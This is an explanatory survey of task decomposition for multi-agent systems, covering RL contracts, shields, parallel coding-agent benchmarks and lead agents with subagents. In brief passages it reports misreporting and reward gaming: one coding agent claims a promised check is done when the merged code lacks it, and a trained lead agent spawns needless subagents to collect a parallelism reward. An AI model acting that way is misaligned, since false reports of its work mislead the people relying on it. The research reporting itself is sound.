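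The generator task fails the third condition, because starting the generator in a flooded room leads to a dead end. If the designer deletes that transition, the construction works. The automaton for starting the generator then reads three events: unlocking the door when the pipe is already fixed, fixing the pipe when the door is already unlocked, and starting the generator. Agent 2 needs one message, after agent 1 finishes both of its jobs. The message must identify the stage as well as the event, so "the door is unlocked" is not enough. Agent 1 can supply the stage because it does both jobs. In other tasks, the agent that reports an event may not know what its teammates have already done.

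The construction also produces many automata, one for each transition. The three-agent buttons task has 12 transitions, so it needs 12 small automata, whereas projection gave three larger ones.

### What a contract contains

A contract has five parts:

- a subtask, made up of one or more indexed events;
- an automaton, which is the parallel composition of the small automata for those events;
- a time limit for each event;
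- a required probability of success for each event;
- a dispatch rule, which gives the probability of each possible next event once one has succeeded.

The agent may assume that its teammates will not interfere and that its event starts only at the right stage, from a situation in which the previous event could have ended. In return, it must bring about the event from every such situation within the time limit and with at least the required probability.

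Klukas and Neary adapted this from a general theory of contracts in engineering, set out by Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues in *Contracts for System Design* (2018). Its main benefit is interchangeable parts. If the rook can meet a contract that the knight holds, the designer can give it to the rook without rechecking the other contracts, as long as the new assignment is possible. The knight could not take both presses for the last gate, for example, because it cannot stand on two plates at once.

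### Dividing a required success rate

The method for setting the required probabilities comes from *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), in which Neary, Verginis and colleagues trained a separate policy for each section of a labyrinth and then joined the policies into a route. If each policy succeeds with at least a certain probability from every position where it might start, that minimum holds wherever the previous policy stopped. The whole route therefore succeeds with at least the product of these minimum probabilities, even if the failures aren't independent.

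Suppose a team must succeed 95% of the time and its plan consists of three contracts in sequence. If the requirement is divided equally, each contract must succeed with probability 0.983, since 0.983³ is about 0.95. If training brings the first contract to 0.999 but the second stops improving at 0.96, the third must reach 0.95/(0.999 × 0.96), or about 0.991. If the second stops at 0.94, the plan falls short of 95% even if the other two contracts always succeed, and the team needs another agent for that contract or another route.

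This happened in the labyrinth, where the shortest route passed through rooms with lava. The policy for one of them had to succeed 97% of the time but reached only 88%, so the planner switched to a longer route around the lava and trained the policies for it. The system met its 95% target in under two million training steps, compared with about 30 million for a single policy. Neary, Verginis and colleagues point out that the comparison is not entirely fair, because their method was given the beginning and end of each section in advance.

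A designer can also divide the permitted failures by addition. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Low and colleagues, 2024) does this for two agents that act at the same time. If the team may fail 5% of the time, one agent could have a limit of 2% and the other 3%. The reasoning is the same as for the lower bound on team success in the buttons task, and it doesn't depend on the order of events. When failures are rare, addition requires only a slightly higher success probability from each contract than multiplication does. For three equal contracts, the figures are 0.9833 and 0.9830.

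### Assigning by measured ability

For the maze, Klukas and Neary also had to decide which agent should take each contract. Their algorithm, IHA-MARL, finds out during training:

1. An optimizer chooses a route, an agent for each event on it and a required probability for each contract. It looks for the choice that meets the team's target with the least total improvement over the agents' current success rates.
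2. Up to ten of the chosen agents' policies, those furthest below their requirements, train for 1,250 episodes each.
3. Each trained policy runs 128 test episodes, and the algorithm records its success rate.
4. The optimizer chooses again with the new figures. Once a policy has trained for 5,000 episodes, the optimizer treats its success rate as final.

The loop ends when every chosen policy meets its requirement, when no assignment can reach the target or when the training budget runs out.

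Klukas and Neary report one run in detail. The algorithm started with the upper route and gave the first yellow press to the king, which succeeded 1% of the time. Untrained policies all have an estimated success rate of 0, so at first the optimizer had no data favoring the knight. Giving that press to another piece would not have been enough, because only the king can do the final step of reaching the throne, and it succeeded by this route in only 55% of tests. After 0.94 million training steps, the algorithm switched to the lower route. The table shows the measured success rates on that route, with a dash where the current plan did not use an event.

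| Event on the lower route | 1.31 million steps | 1.88 million | 2.50 million | 2.75 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First blue press | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Red press | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blue, then yellow | 0.00, 0.98 | 0.00, 1.00 | – | 0.98, 1.00 |
| Yellow, then blue | – | – | 1.00, 0.02 | – |
| Press of plate P | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| King reaches the throne | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

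The algorithm moved the red press and the first blue press to the knight. It briefly tried reversing the order of the later yellow and blue presses, then gave plate P to the rook, which left the knight free for the later blue press. The product of the final rates is 0.99 × 1 × 0.98 × 1 × 1 × 0.99, or about 0.96, just above the target of 0.95. This product excludes the events in which agents step off plates, because the published figures omit them. The target discounts rewards that take more events to reach, so it is not exactly a success rate for the team. The trained team completed the maze in the one demonstration that Klukas and Neary report.

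The guarantee behind the product requires worst-case probabilities, but the algorithm uses averages from tests. A policy that always succeeds from nine starting cells and always fails from a tenth could score 0.9, although its worst case is 0. Because test results also vary by chance, even 128 successes in 128 tests support only a rate of at least 97.7%, with 95% confidence. Six policies at that rate would give a product of about 0.87. Klukas and Neary acknowledge that their estimates are not certified lower bounds.

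### Keeping out of the way

While one agent works on an event, all the others follow an *idle policy*. Klukas and Neary assume every agent has such a policy, and that idle agents don't affect the surroundings or the movements of the working agents. This assumption is weaker than independent dynamics, because agents working on an event as a group may still affect each other. IHA-MARL gives each event to a single agent, so it has no such groups.

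In the maze, an idle agent stands still. Agents can share cells, so it never blocks the others. If it is on a plate, it keeps the plate pressed, so two plates can be down at once even though the agents take turns moving. Random slips affect only agents that try to move, so an idle knight cannot slide off its plate.

Standing still can cause problems in some places. In the repairs task, a finished agent that stands still in the hazardous area blocks its teammate. The teammate's contract might not show this, because its starting situations include the surroundings and the working agent's own position, but not the positions of idle agents. A designer who knew about the area could add "leave the area" to the team's automaton as a separate event, which would make it safe to stand still afterward.

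The assumption also rules out parallel work, because the team attempts only one event at a time. If the knight needs 12 steps to reach the blue plate and the rook needs 15 to reach the yellow one, they take 27 steps in turn instead of 15 together. In one benchmark task, two cooks prepare soup that takes 20 steps to cook. The algorithm treats the cooking as an event, so neither cook can fetch a dish while the soup cooks.

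In exchange, training can resemble the real task more closely than it does in DQPRM, where agents practice with simulated teammates. An agent starts its contract only after the earlier events have finished, and its teammates then stand still, as they did in training. For future work, Klukas and Neary suggest running independent contracts at the same time and relaxing the assumption that teammates stay idle.

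### Results on three benchmarks

Klukas and Neary compared IHA-MARL with LOTaD and the two baselines that Shah and colleagues used, on three tasks: the three-agent buttons task, the four-button task and the kitchen with separate rooms. They trained each method with five random seeds. IHA-MARL's teams succeeded in 100% of the final evaluations in all three tasks, while the other methods' reliability varied by task. Its episodes were about as long as the other methods', though somewhat longer in some tasks, which fits with the agents taking turns.

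In separate timing tests with three seeds, the other methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. The table gives the median times in seconds.

| Method | Three-agent buttons | Four buttons | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHA-MARL | 1.1 | 1.9 | 132 |
| LOTaD | 10.2 | 14.7 | 1,369 |
| Whole task for every agent | 10.3 | 14.1 | 1,400 |
| ATAD's best-scoring split | 10.8 | 15.7 | 1,447 |

This is weak evidence that contracts themselves speed up learning. IHA-MARL stored its values in tables, while the other methods trained neural networks, which takes more computation per step. IHA-MARL also counted each team step once, while the others counted it once per agent, so the same limit gave them fewer team steps. And the tests measured the time to reach a fixed step limit, not the time to reach a given success rate. The success rates are better evidence, but none of the three tasks tests what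 happens when an idle agent gets in the way.

### Promises between agents that act at the same time

Earlier work on contracts in reinforcement learning let agents act together. In *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023) studied nine road intersections. The controller at each intersection must keep its queues to at most 20 cars for 100 steps, and may assume that its neighbours do the same.

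Assumptions like these can become circular. If all nine intersections are overloaded, it can still be true of every controller that it would have succeeded if its neighbours had. Kazemi and colleagues avoid this by induction over time. All the queues must start within the limit, and each controller must keep its own queue within the limit at the next step as long as its neighbours' queues are within it now. The maze contracts avoid the problem more simply because each event relies only on events that have already finished.

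To prepare for neighbours it doesn't control, each intersection's controller trains against an imaginary opponent that makes them behave as badly as they can while still keeping their promises. The controller learns the policy that does best against this opponent, and its success rate there is a lower bound on its success rate with any neighbours that keep their promises. Multiplying these bounds gives a lower bound for the whole network, so if each of the nine controllers succeeds at least 99% of the time, the network succeeds at least 0.99⁹, or about 91%, of the time.

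This method needs no idle policy but needs constant communication. At every step, each intersection must receive information on whether its neighbours' queues are below 10 cars, between 10 and 20, or above 20. The bound may also be pessimistic, because real neighbours are rarely as unhelpful as the opponent.

Other researchers have used promises to keep agents safe. A *shield* is a filter that blocks any action that could lead to a forbidden situation. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) give each car in a line its own shield, which sees only that car and the one in front. Without further assumptions, no such shield exists for most of the cars, because the unseen car behind may hit even a carefully driven car, which then can't control its distance to the car ahead. Each car therefore assumes that the car behind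 will not hit it, and that car's own shield guarantees this. The cars don't need to communicate on the road, and computing the shields takes seconds instead of hours. But the promises must run in one direction, from the back of the line to the front.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) lets agents rely on each other's promises in both directions. Suppose the opener and the walker stand at opposite ends of a corridor one robot wide, and each can enter or wait. Only entering together is unsafe. If each robot's shield must allow for anything the other robot might do, both will wait forever. If the opener promises to wait, the walker's shield can let it enter.

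Adalat and colleagues check all the promises together. They look for a set of situations where every agent has at least one permitted action, and where every combination of permitted actions keeps all the promises and leaves the team in the set. If the team starts in this set, no promise can fail first and cause the others to fail.

One of their tasks resembles the chess maze. Two holders stand on plates to keep doors open while a runner crosses to a goal, and the runner must always have a way back. The holders promise not to leave their plates before the runner reaches the goal. Without this promise, the runner's shield must keep it out of the doorways and everything beyond them. In the chess maze, the knight stays on its plate because idle agents stand still. In this task, the contract requires the holders to stay, and the check confirms that they can, even though all three agents may act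 at the same time.

This requires a model of the environment and a search through possible sets of promises. In the largest tasks, the program examined up to 12,001 sets and certified up to 390. A learning algorithm then chose among the certified sets by the reward the team earned, much as LOTaD chooses among splits. These contracts cover only safety and give no probability of success. A team that never moves would keep all its promises, so the agents still have to learn from the reward how to reach the goal.

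## Two coding agents working separately in one codebase

In the mazes and kitchens, a designer could list the important events before the agents started. Software has far more possible dependencies, and often nobody has listed them. A *coding agent* is a language model that can read and edit files and run programs. Developers now run several of them on one *codebase*, the set of files that makes up a program. Each agent writes one feature in its own copy of the code and cannot see the other agents' edits. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, then merges the copies.

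The team's goal is a merged program that passes the tests for both features. Each agent builds one feature and can test it only in a copy of the codebase that lacks the other. If both agents change the same lines, Git cannot combine the changes automatically and reports a *merge conflict*. The conflict reveals a dependency that neither agent saw. Other dependencies cause no conflict and go unnoticed until someone runs the merged code and it fails.

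### Two requests for one function

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, work through a conflict in Ansible, a program for managing servers. A function called `isidentifier` checks whether a piece of text is a valid variable name. Two developers want to change it:

- The first wants the same rules in versions 2 and 3 of the Python language. The function should reject names with accented letters, such as "křížek", and the reserved words True, False and None.
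- The second wants an option called `allow_dotted`. With the option on, the function should accept a path such as "foo.bar" if every part between the dots is a valid name.

The first agent replaces the body of the function. The second adds the option and a few lines above the old body. Each version passes its own agent's tests:

| Version of the function | Rejects "křížek" | Accepts "foo.bar" with the option on |
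|---|---|---|
| Original | No | No, the option does not exist |
| First agent's | Yes | No, the option does not exist |
| Second agent's | No | Yes |
| Joint solution | Yes | Yes |

Git reports a conflict here, and keeping either agent's version loses the other feature. The joint solution is short, with the second agent's option and extra lines followed by the first agent's rules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found it when one agent had both requests, and also when the second agent started from the first one's finished code. Two agents working at the same time failed in every arrangement that Mediratta and colleagues tried, even when each had read the other's request and could send messages.

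*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) gives an example of two agents making incompatible changes. One agent renames an invoice field from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in whole cents, while another writes a function that adds up invoices using `amount`. The agents edit different files, so Git merges their changes without a conflict, but the new function uses a field that no longer exists.

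The invoice example has the same fault as the generator task, because the second agent's local event set is missing a coordination event, the renaming. The Ansible conflict is more like the robots' narrow corridor, because both agents need the same place in the code.

### The gap between one agent and two

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) measures how often pairs of agents get past such dependencies. It has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. The researchers wrote groups of two to twelve features for the same version of a library, and any two features from a group make a task. They also wrote one solution per group that passes the tests for all its features, so every task is solvable. In 77.3% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict.

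In the paired design, each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the codebase. The agents can message each other at any time, and a message appears in the recipient's next step. A small language model resolves trivial merge conflicts, such as differences in indentation, so they don't count against the pair. In the solo design, one agent writes both features. In both designs, the final code must pass both sets of tests.

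Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent with the same model. Single agents and pairs worked on the same features, so the features' difficulty alone cannot explain the gap. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. They reduced merge conflicts for most of the models but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents that sent a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the others. But in one failed run, two agents had agreed on exactly which lines each would edit without ever discussing what values their code should use.

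Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs and sorted them by cause:

- In 42%, an agent had wrong *expectations* about its partner. One agent said where it would insert a set of filters, for example, and its partner carried on as if that code would not exist.
- In 32%, an agent broke a *commitment*. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it done, but the merged code did not contain it.
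- In 26%, *communication* failed. One agent asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and got no answer.

The first group has no counterpart in the earlier cases, because a reward machine that receives an event always moves to the next state. A language model can learn of the same event from a message and still continue with its old plan, so adding the event to its local event set is not enough. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to this, because models learn to distrust claims they cannot check, and an agent cannot open its partner's copy of the codebase to check what the partner says about it.

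### What changed with newer models

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) published a rerun of the benchmark with GPT-5.5, in which a single agent passed 56% of the tasks and pairs passed 51%, a smaller gap than before. However, these pairs also shared a Git repository, through which each agent could fetch the other's code while it worked, so this gap is not directly comparable with the earlier one.

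The merge records suggest that the repository accounted for much of the difference. Only 13% of pairs produced two versions that merged cleanly. In 32%, both agents ended up with identical code. In the other 56%, the versions conflicted and the evaluation used only the first agent's version. At least 38 of the 51 percentage points must therefore come from successful pairs in which one agent had already combined both features in its own copy before the merge.

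Fetching a partner's code can also go wrong. The May report describes agents that each pulled in the other's changes and ended up losing one of the features. In 72% of the failures, no tests ran because the final code did not load or Git could not apply the edits.

The software that runs the model matters too. On 50 tasks, GPT-5.5 alone passed 54% in Codex, OpenAI's coding program, and 56% in another program. Pairs with a shared repository passed 50% in Codex and 42% in the other program. A second report from CooperBench (2026) gives 50% for pairs that also had a shared task list, but with so few tasks, the eight-point difference from 42% could be chance.

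The gap has not narrowed for other pairs. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the tasks. One agent solved 26 and ordinary pairs solved 13, the same ratio as in January. Pairs using the paper's own system, also called Relic, which enforces the team's working rules in software, solved 28. The paper's result for the full benchmark is higher, at 371 of 469 tasks (79.1%), but it excludes 183 tasks that the researchers judged to be broken. The 371 successes are 57% of all 652 tasks, about the same as GPT-5.5 achieved alone.

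### Agents that may not know of each other

Agents in CooperBench know that they have a partner. In a large company, two developers may each send an agent into the same code without having heard of each other. Mediratta and colleagues built a benchmark for this situation, ParallACT, and published results in November 2026. It contains 155 pairs of requests from 11 codebases, in two families:

- In the 85 *contradictory* pairs, such as the one from Ansible, both requests change the same code. Merging two correct solutions fails, but a joint solution exists.
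- In the 70 *complementary* pairs, the two requests have to agree on an interface, such as the name and format of a piece of data. Neither solution alone passes the test, and the two reference solutions together do.

The researchers chose pairs that require coordination, so the results do not show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work. The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. Costs are counts of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, weighted roughly by price. They are scaled so that a single agent given both requests has a cost of 1.

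| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Cost | Complementary: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Second agent starts from the first one's finished code | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| At the same time, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| At the same time, aware but without messages | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Messages through a shared file | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
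| Shared file with set checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Separate inboxes with set checkpoints | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| Messages, and each agent has the other's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

These figures favor the parallel agents because Mediratta and colleagues combined each pair's code in three ways, including with a model trained to resolve conflicts, and counted a success if any of the three worked. Six combinations of open-weight models and coding programs showed the same pattern. On average, success fell from 60% for one agent to 19% for unaware agents on contradictory pairs, and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones.

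Completion rates for the separate subtasks are much higher. On the contradictory pairs, the first agent's code passed its own tests in 68% of runs and the second agent's in 92%. Mediratta and colleagues then let unaware agents run their own tests while they worked, which raised both rates to 98%. If those successes had carried over to the merged program, at least 96% of the merges would have worked (0.98 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.96), but only 38% did. A single agent that could run both sets of tests reached 98%.

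The failures also differed between the families. In 58% of the failed contradictory runs by parallel agents, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination of the two worked, and nearly all of those runs had a merge conflict. In 53% of the failed complementary runs, the code merged cleanly but the two halves used different names, inputs or data formats.

### The channel or its use

Giving Claude Opus 4.8 a way to send messages helped little. Among agents that weren't given their partner's request, only those with inboxes and checkpoints did significantly better than unaware agents on contradictory pairs, and they used nearly twice as many tokens.

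The messages were mostly sensible. Agents discussed the code they shared in 88% of the contradictory conversations and 76% of the complementary ones. But they checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work. About a third of messages went unread, and recipients read only 21–23% of messages before making their first edit.

On the contradictory pairs, agents reached a concrete agreement in 59% of conversations, but 61% of those runs still ended in a merge conflict. In some, the agents had agreed on what to build but not on who would write it, so both wrote the design into the same function, with different variable names or quotation marks. The pair of agents that Khatua and colleagues describe had instead settled where each would edit, but not what to build.

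The last row of the table suggests that messages can carry enough information for the agents to coordinate. When agents could exchange messages and see the partner's request, they succeeded on 56% of contradictory pairs, close to the 62% of a single agent. In 85% of these conversations they named an owner for the disputed code, and those runs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. In 15% of conversations, the agents resolved the conflict by having one do both jobs while the other withdrew.

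The arrangements differ in more than their use of the channel, though. In the last one, the agents were also told that their changes would be merged and that both requests had to hold afterwards, and they could wait up to 90 seconds for a message. With ordinary messaging, they were told only that another agent had "a related requirement". Some of the gain may come from knowing the real objective or from being able to wait.

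### Taking turns

The simplest remedy, shown in the second row of the table, is to have one agent start from the other's finished code. The later agent can then see what changed, and the pair uses about as many tokens as two unaware agents. Success on contradictory pairs rises from 16% to 54%.

In 23% of hand-offs on contradictory pairs, the second agent removed at least half of the lines the first had added. Runs with such a loss met both requests 26% of the time, compared with 55% for other runs. Showing the agents who had made each edit was meant to help, but it raised the share of hand-offs with these losses from 15% to 30% across both families. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task.

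Taking turns also removes the reason for having several agents, which is to save time. If 100 agents need an hour each, the last one starts after 99 hours. A better remedy has to be about as reliable but let some of the work overlap.

### Scheduling the edits in advance

Muku treats coordination as a scheduling problem. Before any agent starts, every job declares its *scope*, the files it will change, along with the interfaces it relies on. A planner then works as follows:

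1. If one job changes an interface that another relies on, the planner puts the first job earlier in the merge order.
2. If two jobs would change the same file, the first keeps it and the second gets a different assignment.
3. The planner sorts the jobs into batches in which no two scopes overlap.
4. Each agent learns which files it may edit and when its work will merge. An agent that relies on a changing interface also receives the new version.

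No two agents edit the same file at once, and every interface change merges before the code that uses it, as long as the scopes are accurate, the agents respect them, and the jobs have no circular dependencies. As with the contracts in the chess-piece maze, someone has to check that these assumptions hold.

Muku tested the planner on a benchmark called NP-Bench, published in October 2026. The benchmark has nine scripted scenarios with simulated agents. The code integrated cleanly in one of them when agents had no coordination, in four when agents received a warning after a teammate's edit, and in all nine with the planner. Warnings worked when the jobs ran one after another, but came too late when the jobs ran at the same time.

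Live agents then attempted the invoice task. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in all 15 runs without coordination, and in all 15 with a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file. With the planner, it succeeded in all 15. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, went from 0 of 5 successful runs to 3 of 5, and GPT-5-Codex went from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5.

These results show that an agent can use the news about `amountCents` when told. They are weaker evidence for scheduling itself, because the planner changed three things at once: its agents received the news earlier, in full detail, and with a merge order. Muku acknowledges that a late but detailed warning might also have worked. In a separate test where two agents needed the same file, all five agents stayed within their scope.

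Muku wrote all the scopes by hand, and the planner cannot detect a wrong one. If nobody had declared that the new function relies on the invoice format, the planner would find no link between the jobs and let both run, and the merged program would break as it does without a planner. In ParallACT, the developers do not know which parts of each other's requests matter, so somebody would have to discover the dependency before a planner could schedule around it.

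### Checking each edit before it happens

A system can also enforce the scopes while the agents work. In Nikolaev (2026), in *Claim Plane*, a language model predicts which parts of which files each feature will need, and ordinary software then decides whether an edit may go ahead. Nikolaev compared two versions:

- The *static* version reserves everything in the prediction at the start. If two predictions overlap, one agent waits for the other to finish.
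- The *dynamic* version reserves only the parts an agent will definitely need. It checks again when the agent wants a part marked as possible, and stops the run if the agent tries to edit anything else.

He tested the policies in August 2026 on 30 CooperBench tasks, half of which the benchmark labels as conflicting. One DeepSeek model predicted the scopes, another wrote the code, and each task ran three times under each policy.

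| Policy | Success, all tasks | Conflicting tasks | Other tasks | Runs in which one agent waited | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always parallel | 23.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 0% | 134 s |
| Static check | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 96.7% | 188 s |
| Dynamic check | 22.2% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 40.0% | 172 s |
| Always in turn | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 100% | 181 s |

The static check more than doubled the success rate, but only by making the agents take turns in almost every run, including 93% of those without a labelled conflict. The predictions were so broad that nearly all overlapped. Nikolaev estimates that using the check was slightly slower than always taking turns, because the system also had to make the predictions. The times are estimated because the model's requests ran one after another.

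The dynamic check was much better at telling conflicting tasks from the others. It made agents wait in 67% of the runs with conflicting tasks and 13% of the rest. But its predictions were too narrow, and it stopped 46 of the 90 runs because an agent tried to edit something outside the predicted scope. In 45 of these, the prediction had named the right file but the wrong part of it. A third of those edits were within ten lines of a permitted part.

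Agents therefore lose time if the scopes are too wide and are blocked from legitimate work if the scopes are too narrow. Nikolaev proposes letting an agent request a larger scope, which the system would check against the other agent's scope, but this study doesn't test that. The study also made prediction easier than usual by giving the models the locations of the reference solutions at the start.

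Enforcement seems to help agents keep their commitments. Du and colleagues had teams of agents write rules after repeated problems, such as a rule that a second agent must review any interface change. They then tested the rules on new agents working on a different program. The new agents' code scored 25.4% for correct behaviour with no rules, 34.6% when the agents could read the rules, and 41.2% when software also enforced them.

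### Cutting where few dependencies cross

NP-Bench and Claim Plane take the two features as given. When a single developer wants a whole program, the designer can still choose where to divide it. Co-Coder, a method that Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, introduced in June, looks for groups of files that depend little on each other. It tries to minimize

T = W + αC,

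where W is the time needed for the longest chain of work that has to happen in order, C is the cost of passing information between agents, and α sets how much that cost counts.

Suppose a program has four files that take 10 minutes each. File 2 relies heavily on file 1, and file 4 relies heavily on file 3. If different agents write the files in either pair, passing the information costs 8. File 4 also uses one function from file 1, at a cost of 1. With α = 1:

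| Split | Longest chain (W) | Information cost (C) | Total (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent writes everything | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| One agent per file | 20 | 17 | 37 |
| Files 1 and 2 together, files 3 and 4 together | 20 | 1 | 21 |

Four agents are no faster than two here, because files 2 and 4 have to wait for files 1 and 3 in any case.

Since the files don't exist yet, a language model first writes an outline listing each file's functions and the other files it will use. Co-Coder turns the outline into a network of dependencies. Each file that many others rely on gets its own agent, and files that rely on many others go into one group. A standard algorithm clusters the remaining files. An agent can start a file as soon as the files it relies on are finished.

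Yang and colleagues tested the method on 28 Python projects, using gpt-5-mini for every agent. The table gives averages for the 18 larger projects.

| Method | Tests passed | Time | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20.1% | 2,756 s | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 23.3% | 1,771 s | $1.65 |
| Claude Code's agent teams | 16.3% | 680 s | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 34.1% | 1,315 s | $0.67 |

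On the ten smaller projects, Co-Coder passed 68.1% of the tests, compared with 56.8% for one agent, and again took about half the time. The comparison with agent teams in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, is less reliable. Claude Code was running another company's small model, and on one project its teams spent an average of two cents and passed no tests, so some runs may have stopped early.

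Co-Coder's advantage over a single agent tended to grow with the number of dependencies per file, as long as the files formed separate groups. If almost every file depends on almost every other, the algorithm puts them all in one group and a single agent writes them in order. This eliminates the time savings but does no other harm.

A wrong outline is more dangerous. If it omits a dependency, an agent may start a file before the interface it needs exists and have to guess at the interface. In Co-Coder, a lead agent provides a partial safeguard by testing the finished program and sending each failure back to the group responsible.

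The method also needs someone who sees the whole job before the work begins. The two Ansible developers had no such person. If they had, splitting the work on `isidentifier` would not have been worthwhile, and that person would have given both requests to one agent.

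## A lead agent that hands subtasks to subagents

The two Ansible developers had no agent that saw the whole job, but many systems built from language models have one. This *lead agent*, which many papers call an orchestrator, splits the job and starts a *subagent* for each piece. The subagents work at the same time without seeing each other, and each sends back a report. The lead agent combines the reports into an answer, or starts more subagents if something is missing.

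*SwarmBench* (2026) describes a lead agent that creates subagents while it works, so the subtasks aren't fixed in advance. The lead agent chooses a role, a model, a set of tools and a local context for each subagent. The local context is the text that a subagent starts with, including its subtask. Like a local event set, it limits what the subagent knows about the rest of the work. But the lead agent writes it in ordinary language, so no bisimilarity check can show whether something is missing.

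### What a subtask description has to contain

Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes the system behind Claude's Research feature. The lead agent plans the research and saves the plan, in case the conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once. It then starts subagents that search in parallel and condense what they find. When the lead agent has enough material, a separate agent adds the citations.

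At first, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In the example that ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* retells, one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Nothing in the instructions divided the subject between them, so they duplicated some work and missed other parts. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's list of what each subagent needs:

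- an objective;
- a format for its report;
- guidance on which tools and sources to use;
- clear boundaries for its task.

The lead agent also needed rules about how many subagents to start, because early versions sometimes started 50 for a simple question. Under the later rules, one agent looks up a simple fact in 3 to 10 tool calls, and only complex research gets more than 10 subagents.

Even a description with all four parts can leave out a dependency. Suppose a lead agent has to find people who sit on the boards of two companies, and gives each company to a different subagent. One subagent lists the first company's directors from an annual report published in March, and the other lists the second company's directors from its current website. A director who moved from the first company to the second in May appears on both lists, so the lead agent wrongly reports that she sits on both boards.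 Each list is correct for its date, but the subagents needed to use the same date, and neither could see which date the other was using.

### The gain and what it cost

Anthropic tested a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, both released in 2025. On an internal test of research questions, the team scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. If the maximum score was 100%, the single agent must have scored below 53%, so it had a lot of room for improvement. The team did best on questions with many separate parts, such as naming the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500.

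ZenML, a software company that summarised the post, reports that the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A single research agent also uses more tokens than a chat, so splitting the work increases token use by a smaller factor. ZenML also reports that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. The team may therefore have done better than a single agent largely because several agents can use more tokens on a question, and the comparison doesn't separate this from the benefit of dividing the work well.

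### Training the lead agent to split

The lead agent in Anthropic's system follows written instructions on how to divide a job. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes a lead agent trained by reinforcement learning instead. The training updates only the lead agent. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the training algorithm treats their reports as observations, like the results of a web search.

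When the subagents are frozen, the training algorithm doesn't have to assign credit among them. That would be hard, because a correct final answer doesn't show that every subagent did its part well. Freezing them also keeps the lead agent's environment stable while it learns.

The lead agent's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf.

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. On its own, it led to what Moonshot calls *serial collapse*, in which the lead agent settles into doing everything itself and never finds out whether splitting the work would help. The term r_parallel therefore rewards the lead agent for starting subagents. But it can earn that reward by starting many subagents without dividing the work sensibly, which Moonshot calls *spurious parallelism*. The term r_finish discourages this by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete. The weights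 on these two added terms, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so that by the end only the final result is rewarded.

A pointless subtask can still be easy to finish, so r_finish can't catch every needless split. Moonshot also limits the number of *critical steps*, which measure how long the job takes when subagents run in parallel:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (the lead agent's steps + the slowest subagent's steps).

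Suppose the lead agent uses one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 20 steps, and another step to write the answer. Counting only the slowest subagent, the job takes 1 + 20 + 1 = 22 critical steps. If the lead agent divides the same work evenly, each subagent needs 14 steps and the total falls to 16. A fourth subagent with a useless five-step task would waste tokens without changing either total.

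The training tasks included searching many sources and analyzing long documents, which a single agent could rarely finish within the step limit. The prompts never told the lead agent to split the work. The table compares the trained system with a single Kimi K2.5 agent.

| Test | One agent | Lead agent with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, facts that are hard to find online | 60.6% | 78.4% |
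| WideSearch, collecting many items | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test of very large jobs | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The team also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. The speedup grew with the target score, because higher scores take more searches and a single agent has to run them one after another.

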